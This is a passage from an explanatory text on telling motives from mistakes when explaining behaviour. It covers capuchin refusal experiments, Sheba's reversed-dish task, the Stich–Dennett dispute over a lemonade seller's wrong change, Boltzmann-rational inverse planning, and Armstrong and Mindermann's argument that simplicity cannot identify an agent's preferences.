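The refusals have at least two other explanations. Seeing a grape may make cucumber less attractive, whoever gets the grape. Or the monkey may be disappointed in the experimenter, who plainly has grapes and could have given her one. Neither explanation requires the monkey to compare herself with her partner. All three motives predict refusals when a person gives the partner a grape, so that condition cannot distinguish between them.

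| Condition | Dislike of unequal treatment | Frustration at the visible grape | Disappointment with the experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grapes, both get cucumber | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A person gives the partner a grape | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A person puts a grape in an empty compartment | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| A machine gives the partner a grape | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |

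Brosnan and de Waal included the empty compartment for this purpose. Their monkeys refused more often in that condition than when no grapes were in sight, so part of the effect did not need a partner. But they refused even more often when a partner got a free grape. All five monkeys refused less often as the session with the empty compartment went on, whereas refusals rose over the session with the free grape. Five monkeys would all change in the same direction by chance one time in sixteen, so neither trend could reach the usual standard of significance.

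One weakness of the empty compartment as a control is that it takes away the partner's company as well as her grape, and a monkey may behave differently when she is alone. Many later experimenters kept the partner in place, held up a grape before the trade, and then gave both monkeys the poorer food. In that test, a monkey frustrated at not getting the grape still has a reason to refuse the food, but one who minds only unequal treatment does not.

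Another version of the frustration account is that monkeys refuse poor food after getting better food themselves. Fletcher (2008) describes work by Roma and colleagues that suggests capuchins do this. But Brosnan and de Waal's monkeys got only cucumber within a session, and Fletcher thinks a later experiment ruled this version out.

### Pooling the experiments

Most of these experiments used only a handful of animals, and their results conflict. Ritov, Völter and colleagues, in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024), therefore asked other researchers for their raw data. They obtained data from 23 studies in which an animal could accept or refuse what it was offered. These included the 2003 capuchin study and covered 302 animals of 18 species, with 60,430 observations in total.

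They compared the odds that an animal would refuse in different conditions. The table converts their results from a logarithmic scale, so 1 means no difference. For example, if an animal refuses 20% of offers, multiplying its odds of refusing by 1.67 raises the refusal rate to about 29%.

| Comparison | Studies | Animals | Odds of refusing multiplied by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 23 | 302 | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
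| Better food on show, against none on show | 23 | 302 | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| Partner treated better, against better food merely on show | 17 | 244 | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |

The last row distinguishes between the motives. Once an animal had seen the better food, whether a partner got it made no difference on average. Ritov and colleagues report no evidence of inequity aversion in tasks of this kind and conclude that the results fit disappointment better. They preregistered only the first comparison and call the other two exploratory.

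An average over 18 species could hide a real effect in one of them. For capuchins alone, the last comparison uses three studies and 30 monkeys and gives a multiplier of 1.39, with an interval from 0.86 to 2.29. A capuchin's odds of refusing might therefore more than double when her partner gets the grape, or might not change. The evidence that the sight of better food frustrates capuchins is no stronger, since that effect was also not significant when Ritov and colleagues analysed capuchins separately.

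In a supplement, Ritov (2024) tests whether disappointment with the experimenter explains the refusals, using the only two studies that compared human givers with machines, one of nine chimpanzees and one of twelve long-tailed macaques. The odds of refusing were about 15 times higher when a person handled the better food than when a machine gave it to the partner (interval about 4 to 200). Dislike of unequal treatment does not easily explain this, because the partner does equally well when a machine gives the food. But a person picking up a grape may also draw more attention to it than a machine does, so the difference could still come from frustration at the food. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to ensure that the animal looks at the grape equally often in both conditions.

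Schweinfurth and Call, writing before the meta-analysis, give the best argument on the other side. In five sets of capuchin data, the experimenters handed out unequal food without asking the monkeys for a stone or any other work. The monkeys did not refuse, although the better food was just as visible. If the sight of a grape were enough to make a monkey refuse cucumber, these monkeys should have refused too. Perhaps capuchins object to unequal food only when they have worked for it.

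That idea also predicts that a monkey who has to work should object if her partner gets the same food without working. This comparison in Ritov's supplement shows no increase in refusals, but it covers only ten studies and 87 animals, 19 of them capuchins. So neither side has a good explanation of why work matters.

Schweinfurth and Call also count nine sets of capuchin data that show inequity aversion in tasks involving effort, and six that do not. Some of the positive results came from experiments outside the meta-analysis, in which one monkey pulled a drawer to choose between two divisions of food. In one of these, capuchins preferred equal shares to getting more than a lower-ranking partner, but not when a screen hid the partner and the food stayed the same. A follow-up found this preference only when both monkeys had worked for the food. Even if the finding holds up, reluctance to get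 *more* than a partner is a different motive from resentment at getting less.

The meta-analysis also left out experiments on dogs, which have often found inequity aversion but measure it differently, and it included only five bonobos. A few months later, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) reported inequity aversion in bonobos in the same journal, in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*. They had submitted the paper just before the meta-analysis appeared, so it is not a reply.

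The capuchins' refusals are therefore poor evidence for a sense of fairness. Frustration is a better supported explanation across species, and it can still be a rationalizing one. If the grape makes the monkey stop wanting cucumber, she has no reason to trade a stone for it. But if she is hungry, still wants the cucumber and throws it away in a fit of temper, the refusal is a failure of self-control. To test whether she still wants it, an experimenter could offer her the same piece a minute later, with the grapes out of sight, and also give her the chance to get it back while the grapes are still in view. The second test is needed because taking the cucumber at once in the first would show only that the effect is brief.

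### The reversed dishes

It is hard to find any motive for what a chimpanzee called Sheba did. In *Responses to quantity*, Boysen and Berntson (1995) gave two chimpanzees a task in which one of them pointed to one of two amounts of food. The other chimpanzee received that amount, and the one who pointed received what was left. To get more, she had to point to the smaller amount.

Neither animal consistently pointed to the smaller dish, and both preferred to point to the larger. With dishes of one and four sweets, a chimpanzee who always points to the larger dish gets one sweet per trial. She would average two and a half if she pointed at random, and get four if she always pointed to the smaller dish. Sheba therefore did worse than she would have done by pointing at random.

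Sheba may have pointed to the larger dish because she wanted her companion to have more, and nothing in the food trials rules this out. Alternatively, she may not have worked out the rule and thought she would get whatever she pointed to.

Boysen had already taught Sheba the numerals from 1 to 4. When the experimenters replaced the food in the dishes with numerals and kept the same rule, Sheba immediately began to choose the smaller number and so got the larger reward. When they put food back in the dishes, she returned to pointing at the larger amount. Boysen, Berntson and colleagues found the same immediate improvement in all the animals they tested (*Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, 1996).

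The numerals are a control condition that keeps the rule, the companion and the reward, and removes only the sight of food at the moment of choice. If Sheba had been generous, she should have kept giving the larger share away. If she had not known the rule, she should have needed time to learn it with the numerals. She apparently didn't need that time, so she must have learned something about the rule during the food trials, although her pointing didn't show it. Boysen and her colleagues conclude that seeing food makes the animal strongly inclined to reach for the larger amount, which interferes with what it has learned.

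Later results fit this explanation. In an experiment by Berntson and others, five chimpanzees with long experience of such tests chose between groups of one to five sweets, some large and some small. Despite this experience, they still tended to pick the group with the greater total mass. The size of the sweets influenced them more than the number, so their choices depended on how the food looked.

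### What else could explain the improvement?

Sheba may have learned the rule quickly from the numerals. These aren't food, so she didn't have to unlearn a habit of reaching for them. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether she succeeded "immediately". An animal has an even chance of getting its first choice right, so experimenters need a run of choices to show that it is succeeding, and it can learn during that run. The best evidence would be the first numeral trial of many animals. If eight out of eight chose the smaller number, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 256.

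On Boysen's account, Sheba had a reason to point to the smaller dish all along, and the numerals only removed an obstacle to acting on it. In *Making sense of animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley suggests that the numerals may instead have made the reason available to Sheba, by giving her a way to think about the amounts that she did not have when she was looking at sweets.

The two accounts differ on how hard it should be to choose between a dish of sweets and a numeral. If temptation is the problem, this should be harder than choosing between two dishes of sweets, since only one option is now food. Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson tested such mixed pairs in 1999. Hurley reports that three of their five chimpanzees did as well as they had with two numerals. The other two performed at chance because one always chose the sweets and the other always chose the numeral.

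Hurley takes the three successes as support for her account. The evidence is weak, because the chimpanzee that always chose the sweets behaved just as the temptation account predicts. Seeing a numeral might also help an animal resist temptation by reminding it of a task it usually does well. Hurley concedes that the two accounts may be hard to tell apart, and that different animals may need different explanations.

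Young children have similar trouble. In an experiment by James Russell and his colleagues, a child could see which of two boxes held a chocolate, and got it only by pointing to the empty box. Children under three kept pointing to the chocolate. Three-year-olds also failed when there was no opponent to deceive, so the difficulty was not just in misleading someone. They did better when they pointed with an arrow on a dial instead of a finger, though not from the first trial. The arrow puts some distance between the child and the chocolate, much as a numeral does for a chimpanzee, but the delay suggests the children still had something to learn.

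### Reasons that belong to one setting

Hurley uses Sheba to argue that an animal can have a reason for acting in one setting and be unable to use it in another. She rejects the view, held by many philosophers, that having a reason requires general concepts, which a thinker can recombine and apply to any subject. A monkey that knows A outranks B and B outranks C may work out that A outranks C, and act on it, but be unable to make the same inference about which of three trees has the most fruit. Hurley presents this as a possibility, not a finding, and calls such abilities "islands of practical rationality".

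People also reason better about some things than others. Psychologists showed them four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7 and asked which to turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but at least nine in ten people get it wrong. They do much better when they have to look for cheats who break a rule that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement. Hurley would not conclude that people lack the general ability, because their language is other evidence that they have it. We have no such evidence for animals, so an observer should not assume that a chimpanzee who reasons well with numerals can reason the same way about sweets.

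Hurley sets two conditions for saying that a reason is the animal's own. The animal must be able to combine the same goal with different means as its information changes, and it must be able to make mistakes. The second condition is hard to meet. Nothing about a thermostat alone, for example, distinguishes failing to reach 20 degrees from succeeding in reaching 18. Hurley thinks that an animal's more complex control of its behaviour, together with its evolutionary history and surroundings, can supply the difference, but she admits that she has no conclusive argument for this.

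The same problem arises for Sheba's food trials. Her pointing at the larger dish could be a failure to get more sweets, or it could be success at a different goal, pointing to the bigger pile. The numeral trials favour the first reading, because there she pointed to the smaller number and got more sweets. If she wanted more sweets in both conditions, that wish and a belief about the rule can explain her choices in the numeral trials. Her pointing at the larger dish was then an error, either because she could not control the response or because the sight of food kept her from using the rule.

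The observer explains the trials that go well by a belief and those that don't by an error, but she changes her explanation only when food appears in the dishes, which she can check before Sheba points. This distinguishes her approach from the free invention of motives that Bennett warned against. Her explanation also makes new predictions. If the experimenters changed the rule so that Sheba received whatever she pointed to, Sheba should soon switch to the larger numeral. With real sweets, she should go on pointing to the larger dish, as before. If she had first eaten enough sweets to want no more, her preference for the smaller numeral should weaken under the original rule. If it did not, her success with numerals might be a routine too, and the observer would have to stop attributing the motive to her in the one setting where it seemed secure.

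## A lemonade seller who gives the wrong change

Unlike Sheba, who could not tell anyone why she pointed to the larger dish, people can usually say what they believe and want. Philosophers still disagree about how to explain even an ordinary human error. The best-known example comes from *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011), first published in 1981. A neighbourhood boy sells Stich a drink at a lemonade stand and gives him two cents too little in change. Stich first assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at mental arithmetic, not that he thinks quarters are worth only 23 cents or wants to cheat.

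Stich gives no price, so suppose a glass costs 12 cents and the customer pays with a quarter. The boy owes her 13 cents (a dime and three pennies) but hands her 11.

### Five ways to be two cents short

The customer should first look at the sign. If the price has gone up to 14 cents, the boy ought to give her 11 cents in change, and the mistake is hers. If the price is still 12 cents, this normative explanation fails, and she has to look for a motive or an error.

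The seller can't have mistaken the quarter for another coin, because no American coin is worth 23 cents. If he had taken it for a nickel, he would have asked for more money. To explain the error by what he believes about the coin, she has to credit him with the strange belief, which Stich mentions, that a quarter is worth 23 cents. He might instead think that the price is 14 cents, or that 25 − 12 is 11. He might know that he owes 13 cents and decide to keep two of them. Or he might know what he owes, mean to pay it, and pick up one penny instead of three.

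| Explanation | His answer to "What is 25 take away 12?" | His change from two dimes (correct: 8 cents) | His change for the next quarter (correct: 13 cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| He thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents | 13 | 8 | 11 |
| He thinks the price is 14 cents | 13 | 6 | 11 |
| He thinks 25 − 12 = 11 | 11 | Probably 8 | 11, unless he works it out again |
| He wants to cheat | 13 | Less than 8, if he thinks he can get away with it | 13 if the customer is counting, otherwise less |
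| He picked up the wrong coins | 13 | 8 | Nearly always 13 |

The last two explanations are the hardest to tell apart, because a cheat can also look embarrassed and pay up when someone catches him. Watching many sales helps. If careless errors are equally likely to favour the boy or the customer, five in a row will favour the boy only one time in 32. The observer has to count the change herself, since customers who get too much seldom complain.

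Stich's own explanation is a little broader than the one in the third row. A boy who is poor at sums will get other subtractions wrong too, and some of those errors will cost him money.

### Why Stich thinks Dennett cannot describe the error

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes the intentional stance. An observer who takes it starts by assuming that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs and never believe a contradiction, then "revises downward" as circumstances require.

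The boy believes that a quarter is worth 25 cents and that a glass costs 12. A perfectly rational boy would therefore believe that he owes 13 cents in change. When he hands over 11, the observer can change her view of his information and suppose that he is wrong about the coin or the price, or change her view of his goals and call him a cheat. But as long as she treats him as perfectly rational, she can't say that he had the right information, meant to be honest and got the sum wrong. Stich points out that people attribute such errors to each other all the time. If they stopped, they would lose their usual way of describing absent-mindedness or slow wits, and of deciding whom to excuse.

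Stich also disagrees with Dennett that people question someone's rationality last. He thinks people suspect the reasoning first when a mistake is familiar, and suspect it last only when the mistake is so odd that they can't imagine making it themselves.

Dennett's theory allows for false beliefs, but he thinks each needs a special history. In *True Believers* he describes a man who telephoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet and asked whether rabbits are birds. The biologist said no, and the man swore and hung up. Dennett says it would take "a bit of a story" to persuade us that the man really believed rabbits are birds. The sources of false belief he lists include illusion, misperception, failing memory and fraud. This list covers a boy who has forgotten the price and one whose brother told him that quarters are worth 23 cents. But a boy who gets the sum wrong starts from true beliefs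 and reasons his way to a false one. Dennett offers his list only as examples, so he could add bad reasoning to it, but he says that failures of rationality raise "particularly knotty problems of interpretation" and sets them aside.

Asking less of a rational agent helps the stance with some cases, but not with the boy's. Stich imagines Oscar, a safety engineer whose data implied that a factory operation was dangerous. Nobody could have known this until a Cambridge professor proved the necessary theorem six months after the explosion. If Oscar believed everything that followed from his data, he knew of the danger and is to blame, which is absurd. The stance can avoid this result by requiring an agent to believe only conclusions it could have reached, much as the "ought" for the crow covered only differences between nuts that it could detect. But the boy could have subtracted 12 from 25 correctly,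 so this weaker requirement still doesn't account for his mistake.

Natural selection also gives little reason to expect the boy to get the change right. Stich objects that selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after eating one food may do well to avoid everything that resembles it, even though most of those foods are harmless. The appeal to selection is even weaker in the boy's case, because our early ancestors did not use money.

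### How far Dennett's reply succeeds

Dennett answered Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves*. Amaya reports in *Agency and Mistakes* that when critics objected that the intentional stance could not explain slips, Dennett called slips "either malfunctions or outcomes of misdesign". On this view, an observer who sees an error should move to the design stance and ask how the boy subtracts and where the process went wrong.

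The other half of Dennett's defence is that the boy's beliefs may be indeterminate. He argues in *True Believers* that when people seem to contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. He denies that this makes belief a matter of opinion, because it is an objective fact that the question of what they believe has no answer in these cases.

Suppose the boy selling lemonade says without hesitation that 25 − 12 is 13, then looks at the 11 cents in a customer's palm and tells her it is the right change for her quarter. We can describe what he says and does in each situation, but it is hard to see what further fact would settle whether he believes he owes her 13 cents or 11.

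In the more usual case, though, the boy says that 25 − 12 is 11, counts out a dime and a penny, and is puzzled when the customer objects. He clearly believes that he owes 11 cents. We can use this belief to predict what he will say, what he will hand over, and his surprise that evening when he finds two extra cents in the tin for each such sale. Dennett himself holds that someone has a belief if the most predictive interpretation of his behaviour includes it. By that test, this boy's belief is as determinate as any other.

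Dennett is more convincing when he turns to the design stance. The boy's false belief explains why he gave 11 cents change, but nothing he believes or wants explains why he got the sum wrong. To explain that, we need to know how he subtracts. Suppose another boy always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column. He will get 25 − 12 right, but if the price goes up to 16 cents, he will work out 25 − 16 as 11 instead of 9 and give each customer two cents too much, an error nobody could predict by asking what he ought to believe.

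An observer who knows that the boy subtracts the smaller digit from the larger can still ascribe beliefs to him. She will say that he wants to give the right change and believes he owes 11 cents, and she will explain that belief by the way he subtracts. Dennett admits that people predict lapses in terms of beliefs and desires, as when a chess player says that his opponent will forget about a knight once the queen moves. But he regards these predictions as rough generalizations that scientists would restate in terms of design or physics if the generalizations ever had rigorous support. Stich objects that this would end the psychology of reasoning, whose findings are about which conclusions people draw from their beliefs. The boy's case supports Stich, because we can make exact predictions from the boy's method and still describe it as a way of getting from two numbers to a conclusion about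 what he owes.

Stich thinks that Dennett could do better by describing *imperfect* agents, each with specified weaknesses of memory or reasoning, and finding out which of them best predicts a given person. This would not legalize illegal chess moves, as Dennett worries, because listing the illegal moves that a beginner tends to make does not change the rules of chess. Likewise, the customer can expect 11 cents while still holding that the correct change is 13. In a later paper that Stich quotes, Dennett accepts that people learn such facts about one another from experience, but insists that they add them to a basic framework of what an agent ought to believe and do. That position is reasonable, but in taking it Dennett gives up the claim that a familiar error forces us to abandon the intentional stance.

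### Charity and humanity

Davidson's principle of charity raises a similar difficulty, since it too tells an interpreter to expect mostly true and consistent beliefs. In *The Normativity of Intentionality*, Yoo quotes Davidson's example of someone who we are certain believes that Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If we take a remark of hers to show that she also believes Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we are probably wrong. Davidson's reason is that beliefs are largely identified by their logical relations to other beliefs, so a change in those relations makes it a different belief. He is not relying on the claim that people seldom contradict themselves.

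Davidson's principle of charity requires only that the customer treat most of the boy's beliefs as true. One wrong sum hardly matters beside everything else the boy knows about coins, lemons and the street where he lives, so charity permits the explanation that he miscounted. It also permits the other explanations, so it does not help the customer choose. If charity required making as many of the boy's beliefs true as possible, the customer would have to call him a thief, because a cheat can be right about the coin, the price and the sum, whereas an honest boy who miscounts has at least one false belief.

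She would start to doubt that by "eleven" he meant the number eleven if nearly all his sums were wrong, for example if he said that 25 − 12 is 11, that 11 + 12 is 40 and that 40 is less than 11. She would no longer be sure what mistake he was making, or whether he was doing arithmetic at all.

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed a different rule, the *principle of humanity*. The interpreter should assume that the other person's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world in much the same way as her own. She may then attribute a mistake to him as long as she can understand how someone in his position would make it. The customer has got sums wrong herself, and has probably never met anyone who thought a quarter was worth 23 cents. Like Stich, she will therefore explain the wrong change by bad arithmetic rather than by a strange belief about the coin.

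Stich's own theory of belief is close to Grandy's principle. He thinks that when we ascribe beliefs to other people, we measure them "not against an idealized standard but against ourselves". So people are hard to describe in terms of belief if they reason very differently from us, but not if they make the same kinds of mistakes we do.

The principle of humanity fits ordinary practice better than the principle of charity does, but it doesn't rule out that the boy cheated, because most people can understand both wanting to keep two cents and forgetting a price. It rules out one explanation in the table and leaves four, which the customer can tell apart only by asking him questions or watching more sales. It also depends on how well she knows people like him. An adult who finds 25 − 12 effortless may decide that nobody could honestly get it wrong, and would do better to learn how children his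 age subtract. Her own mistakes would be an even poorer guide to the behaviour of a chick in a looking-glass alley.

### Mistakes in judgement and slips in performance

Stich himself may misjudge which errors people can understand. He describes Otto, whose job is to order everyone out of the building if a red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. Suppose Otto claims that he had memorized the instructions, was paying attention and saw the light, but "it just never occurred to him" to give the order. Stich says this would be no excuse. He thinks we would look for a hidden motive, because we can't imagine being irrational in that way.

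However, people do fail in very similar ways. Amaya describes someone who decides in the morning to have a milkshake at lunch. At lunch, she notices a good deal on a meal with a soda and orders it. Her earlier plan never comes back to her, though she has not changed her mind about the milkshake. Otto's lapse is stranger, because he was watching for the light and had much more reason to remember. He may well be to blame for it, but we can understand it without assuming a sinister motive.

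Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention*, Amaya distinguishes mistakes that begin in a person's attitudes from mistakes in performance. If the lemonade seller works out the change as 11 cents and hands over 11, his mistake is in his judgement. If he works it out as 13 but picks up one penny instead of three, he has made a slip in performance.

The change he gave has a full rationalizing explanation only if his mistake was one of judgement. In that case, he wanted to give the right change and believed 11 cents was correct, so giving 11 cents made sense to him. This explains the act but not the belief, which came from an error of reasoning.

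For the boy who slipped, the same desire goes with the belief that he owes 13 cents. Together they explain why he reached for the coins and held them out to her, but they give him a reason to hand over 13 cents, not 11. The customer could look for another belief and desire that would explain the 11. Freud thought that slips often reveal motives people find too threatening to admit, so a follower might say that the boy secretly wanted her two pennies. Amaya objects that such motives tend to show up nowhere in a person's life except in the slip they are meant to explain. If the boy is otherwise scrupulous with money, and sometimes gives customers too much, the secret wish adds nothing to the simpler explanation that he picked up the wrong coins.

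A slip can still have an explanation that makes it less random. In another of Amaya's stories, the person who planned to have a milkshake is thinking about her work and walks to the salad bar where she usually eats. Her habit explains this better than a sudden desire for salad would, because it also explains where she went on other days. Suppose that lemonade cost 14 cents all last summer, and the boy got used to giving 11 cents in change for a quarter. This year he knows that the price is 12 cents, but while talking to a friend he gives 11 again. A customer who didn't ask him could easily conclude that he thinks the price is still 14. If he says that it is 12, and gives 13 cents in change whenever he is paying attention, habit is the better explanation. Like the rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants, he is repeating something he used to have a good reason to do.

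Amaya rejects the suggestion in Dennett's reply that such a slip is merely a breakdown in the machinery. The woman who went to the salad bar did so on purpose, in the sense that she walked there and ordered, and her habit is usually sensible. Amaya concludes that an act can be rational enough to count as something a person does, even when she has no belief and desire that justify it at the time. Philosophers who reject this conclusion can still agree on how to correct the boy's mistake. If he misjudged the sum, the customer has to show him that 25 − 12 is 13, or he will make the same mistake with the next quarter. If he slipped, he already knows that, and she only has to show him the change he gave her.

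## A walker that passes the nearer food

The lemonade customer compared her explanations without assigning numbers to them. Psychologists and computer scientists have turned this kind of judgement into a calculation called *inverse planning*. A planner works out which acts would reach a goal, and an observer reverses this by inferring the goal from the acts. For each goal the agent might have, the observer works out how probable those acts would be, then multiplies this by how probable the goal seemed beforehand.

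She needs a model of how agents choose, and it has to allow for mistakes. If she assumed that agents always take the best act, one misstep would rule out a goal for good. The usual model makes the probability of an act proportional to

exp(β × value),

where the value is how good the act is for the agent's goal, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better act. An agent with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β hardly ever errs. In between, agents make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. Researchers call this the Boltzmann rule, after the physicist who used a formula of the same form for molecules.

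### Two apples and a pear

Suppose a walker comes to an apple beside a path that leads on to a pear. Before the walker acts, the observer thinks the probability is 0.9 that it wants the apple and 0.1 that it wants the pear. Stopping is worth 2 more than walking on if the walker wants the apple, and 2 less if it wants the pear.

An agent choosing between two acts takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2β)), which is 0.88 when β is 1. A walker that wants the pear will therefore pass the apple with probability 0.88, and one that wants the apple will pass it by mistake with probability 0.12.

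The walker passes the apple. The observer multiplies the prior probability that the walker wants each fruit by the probability that it would pass the apple if it did. This gives 0.9 × 0.12, or about 0.107, for the apple and 0.1 × 0.88, or 0.088, for the pear. The pear's share of the total is 0.45, so she should still think it slightly more likely that the walker wanted the apple and made a mistake. If the walker then passes a second apple, the same calculation raises the probability that it wants the pear to 0.86.

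| β | Passes if it wants the pear | Passes if it wants the apple | Pear after one pass | Pear after two | Pear after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.86 | over 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.58 |

An observer who thinks the walker is less reliable, with a β of 0.25, assigns a probability of only 0.23 to the walker wanting the pear after the same two passes. The first observer reaches a rationalizing explanation, that the walker wanted the pear, while the second reaches an error explanation, that it wanted an apple and twice failed to stop. Both saw the same walk and started with the same view of what walkers want, so their explanations differ only because they disagree about how often a walker makes mistakes.

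The observer could also try to learn β from the walk. Suppose she starts out thinking the walker is equally likely to be reliable (β = 1) or unreliable (β = 0.25), whatever it wants.

| Explanation | Probability before | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the apple, reliable | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Wants the apple, unreliable | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Wants the pear, reliable | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Wants the pear, unreliable | 0.05 | 0.15 |

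After two passes, it is more probable that the walker wants the pear, but also that it is unreliable. After ten passes in a row, the probability that the walker reliably seeks pears would be 0.97, because an unreliable walker that wanted apples would almost certainly have stopped at one by then.

This reasoning assumes that each mistake is independent of the others, but many mistakes are not. A walker that wants an apple but has a habit of keeping to the path will pass all ten apples for the same reason. An observer who assumes a β of 1 and independent mistakes will wrongly conclude that the odds are about 54 million to one in favour of the pear.

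### Agents that plan badly

An observer who ignores an agent's limits can attribute very odd motives to it. A forum post, *Goal-directedness*, describes a wasp caught in a trap baited with sugar water. "It wanted sugar" is a fair explanation of the wasp's flight, but "it wanted to be in the trap" fits better, because the trap is where it ended up. Similarly, a poor chess player who loses most of his games looks like someone trying to lose. The post proposes explaining behaviour by a goal together with limits on what the agent can work out, know or perceive.

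An act that looks wrong can also be right given the agent's limits. In another of the post's examples, an animal cannot tell sweet berries from poisonous ones. If a sweet berry is worth 2 to it and a poisonous one is worth -100, it ought to leave both alone once more than about one plant in fifty is poisonous. An observer who can tell the berries apart will see it pass up good food and may think it has made a mistake.

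Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, built a model of an agent with limits of this kind and compared it with human judgement. They point out that turning back for forgotten keys one step from the house looks like a slip, but turning back at the bus stop looks like a bad plan. The Boltzmann rule treats every step to the bus stop as a separate slip.

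Their agent can go wrong in three ways. It may confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone who means to spell "fiery" has "firey" in mind. It plans only a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that part of the plan, and then plans again, so it may run into trouble it could have foreseen. It also sometimes does something other than what it planned. The observer calculates which combinations of goals and mistakes would best explain what she has seen.

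In the first experiment, people watched animations of an agent in a maze with three coloured gems, some behind locked doors. Each key worked only once. The animations paused at certain points, and the viewers said which gem the agent was after. In one animation, the agent used its key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem, without collecting the other keys it would need, and got stuck at the second door.

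Viewers decided that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, although they could see that it would never get there. The model with limited planning produced the same inference. The Boltzmann model's estimate shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. This model calculates the value of each act with perfect foresight, and wasting the key has a very low value for an agent that wants the red gem. Under the Boltzmann rule, such an agent would hardly ever waste the key, so the act counts as evidence against the red gem.

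Across all 16 animations, the full model's probabilities correlated at 0.87 with the average judgement of 18 viewers, better than any of the simpler models. In a second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When the agent had built "paer", the viewers took it for a misspelling of "pear", while the Boltzmann model rated "reap" more likely, which the agent could reach in fewer moves. The full model's correlation in this experiment was 0.86.

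The full model did not always fit best. When the agent in the maze took only a few false steps, models that allowed only for slips matched viewers' judgments slightly better. With the blocks, the Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans. Alanqary and colleagues suspect that viewers could put these plans down to slips because they took so few moves to undo.

The Boltzmann model fitted best with a β of 0.125 in the maze and 2 with the blocks. This sixteenfold difference matters for the walker because it suggests that an observer cannot measure β once and use it everywhere. The experimenters tried no value below 0.125, so a lower one might have fitted the maze results better.

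People could name the goal without being able to name the mistake. When there was a mistake, 81% of viewers noticed one in the maze and 70% noticed one with the blocks, but they correctly identified slips in action only 20% of the time. The lemonade customer may likewise be right that the boy meant to give her the correct change, without knowing how he got it wrong.

These experiments show that people's reasoning somewhat resembles the model, but not that people are right about agents in general. The experimenters designed the animations to contain the three kinds of mistake in the model and told viewers which gems or words were possible goals, so viewers didn't have to consider whether the agent had a goal at all or wanted something that wasn't on the list.

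### When the movement is the goal

Some acts look deliberate but serve no purpose the observer can think of. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, studied how people interpret such acts. They showed adults a cartoon character, Tim, who repeatedly jumped and slid left, then jumped and slid right. Some viewers saw him do this in an empty space. Others saw the same movements with coloured balls and boxes added, so that he seemed to be sorting the balls. The experimenters then showed one more move. Tim had to break his left-right pattern to put the last ball in the correct box, so viewers' expectations could show whether they thought he cared about the balls or the pattern.

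Across three experiments, people concluded that the movement itself was the goal, as it is in a dance, only if it looked intentional and was not an efficient way to get anything else. Schachner and Carey attribute this to the number of possible goals. Any movement would satisfy some goal of this kind. If the observer gives all such goals together a probability of 0.1, and there are a thousand patterns that Tim might want to perform, each pattern gets only 0.0001. There are few goals like sorting balls, so each starts with a much higher probability, and observers prefer it whenever it fits the movement.

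The walker that passes two apples may therefore just want to walk past apples. An observer should consider this explanation unlikely, but she cannot rule it out by watching the walker.

### A walker that hates pears

The calculation also assumed that β is positive. With a β of −1, the walker usually picks the *worse* act for its goal. Such a walker that wants the apple would pass it with probability 0.88, the same as a normal walker that wants the pear. The formula contains only the product of β and the value, which stays the same if both change sign. The observer can therefore never tell the two walkers apart, however many apples the walker passes.

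Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is quite general. They describe an agent by its *reward function*, which measures how good each act is in each situation, and its *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's reasoning, biases and blunders. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both. A planner and a reward function fit if the planner, given that reward function, produces the behaviour.

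An observer can make any reward function fit the observed behaviour by supposing a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour regardless. Here are five pairs of planner and reward function that fit the walker.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Chooses sensibly | Pears are good |
| Does the opposite of what a sensible planner would do | Pears are bad |
| Ignores the reward function and walks this way regardless | Everything is worth 0 |
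| Takes whichever act pays most at once | Each act the walker performs is worth 1, any other 0 |
| Takes whichever act pays least at once | Each act the walker performs is worth −1, any other 0 |

The third pair explains the behaviour purely as error and includes no goal. The fourth treats everything the walker does as correct, and its reward function is a movement goal like Tim's.

More evidence of the same kind will not help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, including any experiment she might run. We concluded that the rats had been pressing the lever because they wanted pellets, since they pressed less once illness had put them off the pellets. But a rat that works for food it hates, and comes to love any food that has made it ill, would also press less. Nobody believes such a rat exists, but the experiment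 did not rule it out. The experimenters assumed that illness makes food less attractive and that animals tend to work for what attracts them.

### Why simplicity does not help

The perverse rat sounds complicated, so one could object that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

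1. Take the shortest pair that fits. A program that produces it needs only a short addition to produce the behaviour itself, by running the planner on the reward function.
2. A program that produces the behaviour needs only another short addition to produce any of the last three pairs in the table.
3. So those three pairs are almost as short as the shortest pair there is, and no sensible pair can beat them by more than a few lines.
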